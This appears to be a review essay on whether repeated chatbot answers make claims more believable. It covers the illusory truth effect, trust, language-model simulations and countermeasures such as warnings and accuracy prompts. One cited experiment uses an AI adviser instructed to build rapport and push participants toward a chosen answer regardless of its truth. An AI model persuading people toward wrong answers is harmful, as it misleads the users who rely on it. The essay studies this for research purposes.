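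It isn't yet clear from Talk2AI whether trust grows with use. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire before every session, so the data could show a trend, but the main analysis treats trust as a fixed characteristic of each person. Carrillo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of AI advice by Kahr and co-authors, in which people's earlier trust shaped their later trust and earlier reliance shaped later reliance. If that holds for chatbots, a few good answers early on could make someone more receptive to the advice about magnesium, and a few bad ones could make them less receptive.

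*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a more direct experiment on trust. An AI adviser has several conversations of up to five minutes with each participant. In each one, it tries to get them to choose a particular answer to a question, whether or not that answer is right. Its instructions are to build rapport over the course of the experiment and to respond to the participant's concerns instead of just repeating its initial talking points.

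This design keeps the same adviser but varies what it argues. If people followed its advice more often in later conversations, the reason could plausibly be growing trust or familiarity with the task. A comparison group that got a new adviser for every question would help separate the two. The design leaves little room for the illusory truth effect because the adviser has instructions not to rely on repetition. Participants had also consented to possible deception, which could make them more guarded than someone asking a chatbot about sleep.

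Separating repetition from the other two influences would take at least three groups who use the same chatbot on the same schedule. The first would ask the same question each time and get the same answer in different words. The second would also repeat the question but get a new argument for the same conclusion each time. The third would ask it once, then talk to the chatbot about something else. If the first group ended up more convinced than the third, repetition would be the likely reason, since both would have had equal time to get used to the chatbot. Any further gain in the second group would show what the new arguments added. All three groups would need to rate the claim before the first conversation and again some weeks after the last one.

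### Can language models stand in for people?

An experiment like that would be slow and need many participants. Simulated participants would be much cheaper, and researchers already use language models to imitate people on social media. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* tested whether such simulations reproduce the effect of repetition.

Each of four models played a social media user who scrolled through five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. It rated how true, important, interesting and positive they were in separate runs. The last three ratings helped distinguish the illusory truth effect from the mere exposure effect, which raises ratings of every kind.

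These are the differences between repeated and new statements:

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings. Qwen's truth ratings rose by about as much, but its importance ratings rose even more, which fits mere exposure better than the illusory truth effect. Llama's truth ratings rose only slightly while its other ratings fell, and GPT-5-nano showed no reliable effect on truth. For people who have seen a statement five times, the curve from the text-message study predicts a gain of about 0.65 points on a six-point scale. The four models' gains range from none to well above that.

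A researcher simulating twenty answers about magnesium would first have to choose a model, and that choice could determine the result. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* suggests Gemma as the closest match to people. But Gemma matches a result psychologists already know from human experiments, which gives little assurance that it would also match people over two months of conversations, for which there is no comparable human result.

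The simulation also leaves out the passage of time. Each model received the five feeds and gave its ratings within a single context window, the text a model can use when it answers, so the repeated statement was still available in full when the model rated it. A person who reads about magnesium on Monday has forgotten much of it by the following week. Researchers could imitate forgetting by deleting or summarizing earlier text, but the result would largely depend on how much they chose to remove.

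The experiment collected 336,000 ratings, but that does not make it more like a large human study. The ratings came from four models and 100 statements, and repeating a run under the same conditions gave practically identical answers, so they show little about how much people's responses vary. The posts around a statement also accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as the statement itself. A simulated user's response to the same claim could therefore change considerably if the other posts in the feed were different.

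Simulations may still help researchers try out materials, for example to find differently worded answers about magnesium that mean the same thing. But researchers can't tell from the models' ratings whether reading those answers for two months would change someone's belief, because that depends on human memory and trust.

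## What weakens the effect of repetition?

No known study has tried to weaken the effect of many similar answers from a chatbot. But laboratory experiments suggest that what people do when they first read a claim matters more than any advice they get just before rating it. Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition was much smaller when people judged whether statements were true on first reading them, and that it reversed when the statements came with a falsity cue, meaning any sign that a statement is or may be false.

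Ye and colleagues excluded studies designed to reduce the effect, so their averages mostly compare experiments that used different procedures for other reasons. Other differences between those experiments could explain part of the gap between the averages. Experiments that randomly assign people to procedures are better evidence, but there are fewer of them.

### Judging a claim at the first encounter

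The average effect was 0.10 after early truth judgments, 0.42 after an unrelated task, and 0.47 when participants only read or heard the statements. The interval for the 0.10 effect, −0.03 to 0.23, includes zero, so judging truth early may eliminate the effect. The 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found a much smaller difference, 0.45 in studies with early truth judgments and 0.62 in the others.

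In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) tested whether this protection depends on knowledge. Some participants first rated how interesting statements were, while others rated how true they were. The study focused on false statements, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". In the fourth experiment, 89 students came back two days later, rated the truth of old and new statements from 1 to 6, and then took a quiz on whether they knew the relevant facts.

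| Falsehoods, by first task | New | Repeated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student knew the fact, rated interest | 2.67 | 2.87 | +0.20 |
| Student knew the fact, rated truth | 2.61 | 2.52 | −0.09 |
| Student didn't know the fact, rated interest | 3.96 | 4.10 | +0.14 |
| Student didn't know the fact, rated truth | 3.91 | 4.08 | +0.17 |

Judging truth at the start protected students from falsehoods they had the knowledge to reject (the −0.09 could easily be chance) and made no difference for other falsehoods. An earlier experiment without the two-day delay gave the same pattern. Presumably a student judging the sentence about the leopard thinks of the cheetah and remembers some of that thought later. Extra thinking time alone probably doesn't explain the protection, since it should have helped with unfamiliar facts too.

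On this evidence, judging the first answer about magnesium would do little to help someone who knows nothing about magnesium. Judging the next answer would help more if a doctor had since explained that the evidence for magnesium is weak, because stopping to judge might bring that explanation to mind.

However, another study found that people could resist the effect of repetition even when knowledge could hardly have helped them. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell and colleagues used claims about products with invented brand names, such as Yabu and Pulki. In the first experiment, 527 people read 60 of these claims, did arithmetic for about a minute, and then rated the repeated claims as truer than new ones. In the second, 519 people judged the truth of each claim as they read it, and later rated repeated and new claims about equally.

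Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remember their first verdict and use it instead of the feeling of ease. If so, Brashier and colleagues should have found some protection for unfamiliar facts, at least in the test without a delay. Perhaps they didn't because they told participants not to worry about matching their earlier ratings, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The protection extends beyond Western students and trivia. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) showed headlines about COVID-19 to 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. When people had first rated how interesting the headlines were, repetition raised the perceived accuracy of false ones by 0.11 points in India and 0.12 in the Philippines, on a six-point scale. When they had first rated accuracy instead, repeated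 false headlines scored 0.03 and 0.05 points lower than new ones. Professional content moderators, whose job is to review problematic posts, were also susceptible to repetition, and rating accuracy protected them too.

How long this protection lasts is less clear. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014), in *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, found no effect of repetition ten minutes after people had judged truth, but the effect was back after a week. Ye and colleagues put the limit at about two days and cite two papers for it. In one of them, Brashier and colleagues found the protection intact after two days for facts that students knew.

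Both results could be right if people forget within days how they judged an unfamiliar claim but can still recall facts they already knew. If so, someone who asks about magnesium every three days and knows nothing else about it may lose the protection one answer gave before getting the next.

### Signs that a claim is false

Falsity cues had the largest effect in the pooled data. Without any cue, the average effect was 0.43. With a falsity cue in the exposure phase it was −0.18, so repeated statements seemed slightly *less* true than new ones. The type of cue seems to matter a great deal:

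| Falsity cue in the exposure phase | Reported g | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Correction at the end of the phase | −1.12 | 7 |
| Correction straight after the statement | −0.91 | 2 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| Qualifier such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| Label | 0.04 | 5 |

These figures are hard to interpret. Weighted by the number of estimates, they average about −0.7, far below the −0.18 that Ye and colleagues report for falsity cues as a whole. They make more sense as changes from the uncued effect of 0.43, because the corresponding overall change is −0.66. On that reading, the 0.04 for labels means that they barely changed the effect of repetition, which fits Ye and colleagues' conclusion that labels had no reliable effect. If 0.04 were the effect that remained, labels would have removed almost all of it.

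The ranking could easily change because there are so few estimates for each type. Labels also vary in strength. Ye and colleagues note that a label saying fact-checkers disputed a claim had little impact in earlier research, while the label "false" eliminated the effect.

The unreliable sources were also often more consistently wrong than real sources usually are. In some experiments, for example, participants learned that every statement in a woman's voice was false. Bell and colleagues labelled some product claims "Advertising" and others "Study". Among people who only read the claims, the advertising label made no reliable difference to later truth ratings (p = 0.052). Among those who judged truth from the start, it lowered later ratings slightly. A label may therefore work better if people have to use it immediately.

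### Warnings

A general warning tells people that some of what they will read is false, without saying which parts. In the pooled data, warnings before the exposure phase made no significant difference to the effect of repetition (0.34 with a warning, 0.44 without). Warnings before the test phase made practically no difference (0.38 with, 0.37 without).

Three randomized experiments disagree with the first of these results. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, had people read 36 trivia claims for five seconds each. Some participants first learned that half the claims were false. The test came three to six days later in the first experiment, which had 220 participants, and after 20 minutes in the other two, which had 282 and 404. In the third experiment, some warnings said "some" instead of "half", which made no difference. These are the percentages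 of claims that people rated as true:

| Experiment and warning | New | Repeated | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none | 51% | 70% | 19 points |
| 1: before exposure | 51% | 60% | 9 points |
| 2: none | 48% | 78% | 31 points |
| 2: before test only | 46% | 80% | 34 points |
| 2: before exposure and test | 53% | 65% | 12 points |
| 3: before test only | 49% | 76% | 27 points |
| 3: before exposure and test | 50% | 61% | 11 points |

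A warning before exposure cut the effect by at least half, and the reduction was still present several days later. A warning given only before the test didn't help. Jalbert and colleagues think people normally assume others are telling them the truth, and that an early warning makes them consider alternatives as they read. Someone who reads that biking is the first event in a triathlon might then wonder whether it is swimming.

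Ye and colleagues suggest that the warnings made little difference in their data because many participants were already judging truth in the exposure phase, which also serves as a warning. Participants in the three randomized experiments only read the claims. Ye and colleagues' pooled comparison is also weak because they couldn't tell whether 162 of the 366 estimates involved an early warning, and only 41 clearly didn't. The randomized experiments are better evidence about people who simply read claims, although they all come from one team and found unusually large effects.

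If Jalbert and colleagues are right, standard experiments underestimate the effect of repetition on people who expect to be told the truth. Participants in the text-message study were warned that some statements were false, so the gain of 0.25 points per doubling might be larger for someone who trusts a chatbot and has had no such warning.

### What a chatbot could do

Researchers have tested disclaimers, stated uncertainty and citations with AI systems, but they measured trust, reliance or checking. They did not test whether these features reduce the credibility an answer gains from repetition, so any conclusion about that is an inference.

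A standing disclaimer that AI can make mistakes resembles an early warning, and in the laboratory, warnings worded with "some" worked as well as those with "half". But laboratory participants saw the warning once, in the instructions, whereas a chatbot user sees the same line on every visit. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) gives some reason to think that people stop noticing it. Its participants gave AI disclaimers in a banner at the top an average influence rating of 3.11, almost the same as the 3.12 in the condition with no disclaimer. One participant found the information more trustworthy because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

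More detailed warnings may do better, at least at lowering trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about risk lowered people's trust in language models as a source of health information, but didn't change how confident people were in their decisions about whether to rely on the answers. So someone might trust the chatbot a little less in general and still feel just as sure about taking magnesium.

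Stated uncertainty could work like the qualifier "it is unlikely that", but only if it suggests that the claim is false. "Magnesium probably helps a little" still suggests that magnesium helps, and repetition may make the claim more familiar but not the hedge. Expressing uncertainty can reduce reliance on AI, according to earlier research summarized in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025).

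The format of uncertainty markings matters, however. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces, made people agree with the AI more. Marking it on larger units, which the paper calls relations, made them click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they relied on the marking instead.

Citing a source is more likely to act as a sign of truth than to weaken the effect of repetition. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), correct statements seemed more accurate with citations than with no explanation. That is useful, but *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that people also tend to trust answers whose references are invented or irrelevant. A link to a magnesium trial could therefore make each repetition of an answer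 more convincing, whether or not the trial supports it.

Showing people the evidence for a claim may make them more careful. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the language model less when using the interface (d = 0.44), but they didn't rely on the model measurably less. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest drop in reliance.

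Research on repetition best supports prompting users to judge the answer. Before answering, the chatbot could ask what the user has already heard about magnesium, which might bring the doctor's explanation to mind. Researchers who study AI advice call measures that make people think for themselves "cognitive forcing". According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which summarizes earlier experiments, cognitive forcing may reduce overreliance, but it takes effort. Users might well switch it off.

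Showing a prompt with an occasional answer would achieve little if it protected people only from that answer. On the logarithmic curve, nineteen answers have almost the same total effect as twenty, so prompts would have to protect people from most of the answers or change how they read the ones without a prompt.

A later correction could directly reduce the accumulated belief. For example, a chatbot that remembers past conversations could tell the user that its earlier answers about magnesium were too favourable. Corrections had the largest effects in the pooled data, but even the "delayed" ones came at the end of the exposure phase, not after two months of advice. Brashier and colleagues point out that people often go on believing misinformation after a correction. However, Ye and colleagues think that repeating a false claim in order to correct it is less likely to strengthen belief in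 it than researchers once feared. Since a correction would have to compete with a claim the user had read many times, an experiment with a chatbot could compare one correction with several.

### The cost for true claims

Repetition also makes true statements more believable, so a measure that weakens the effect for all claims also weakens belief in correct advice. The warnings in the experiments by Jalbert and colleagues reduced the effect equally for true and false claims, and people became no better at telling the two apart.

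Suppose a chatbot repeats 100 claims to someone, of which 90 are true. In the first experiment, people accepted about 70% of repeated claims without a warning and 60% with one. If those rates apply to true and false claims alike, the warning stops the person from accepting one false claim and nine true ones. If only half the claims were true, it would stop them from accepting five of each. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. For example, accepting one false claim about a drug dose could easily do more harm than rejecting nine true ones about vitamins.

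Judging truth at first exposure might be more selective, weakening the effect of repetition more for false statements than for true ones, because people can use what they know. Brashier and colleagues analysed only false statements, so their results can't show this. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, had people rate the accuracy of both true and false news headlines on a four-point scale. In their first experiment, with 172 people, repetition raised ratings of true headlines by 0.22 points and false ones by 0.07 when people had first rated how interesting the headlines were. When people had first rated truthfulness, the gains were 0.05 and 0.02. The gain therefore shrank more for true headlines than for false ones, but neither the overall reduction (p = 0.085) nor the difference between true and false headlines was statistically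 significant.

Trust in chatbots involves the same trade-off. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did better on questions the chatbot had answered correctly and worse on those it had got wrong. A measure that targets only false claims, such as a correction, largely avoids this trade-off. But the developer or the chatbot first has to identify the false claims, which is hardest on topics like magnesium, where experts disagree.
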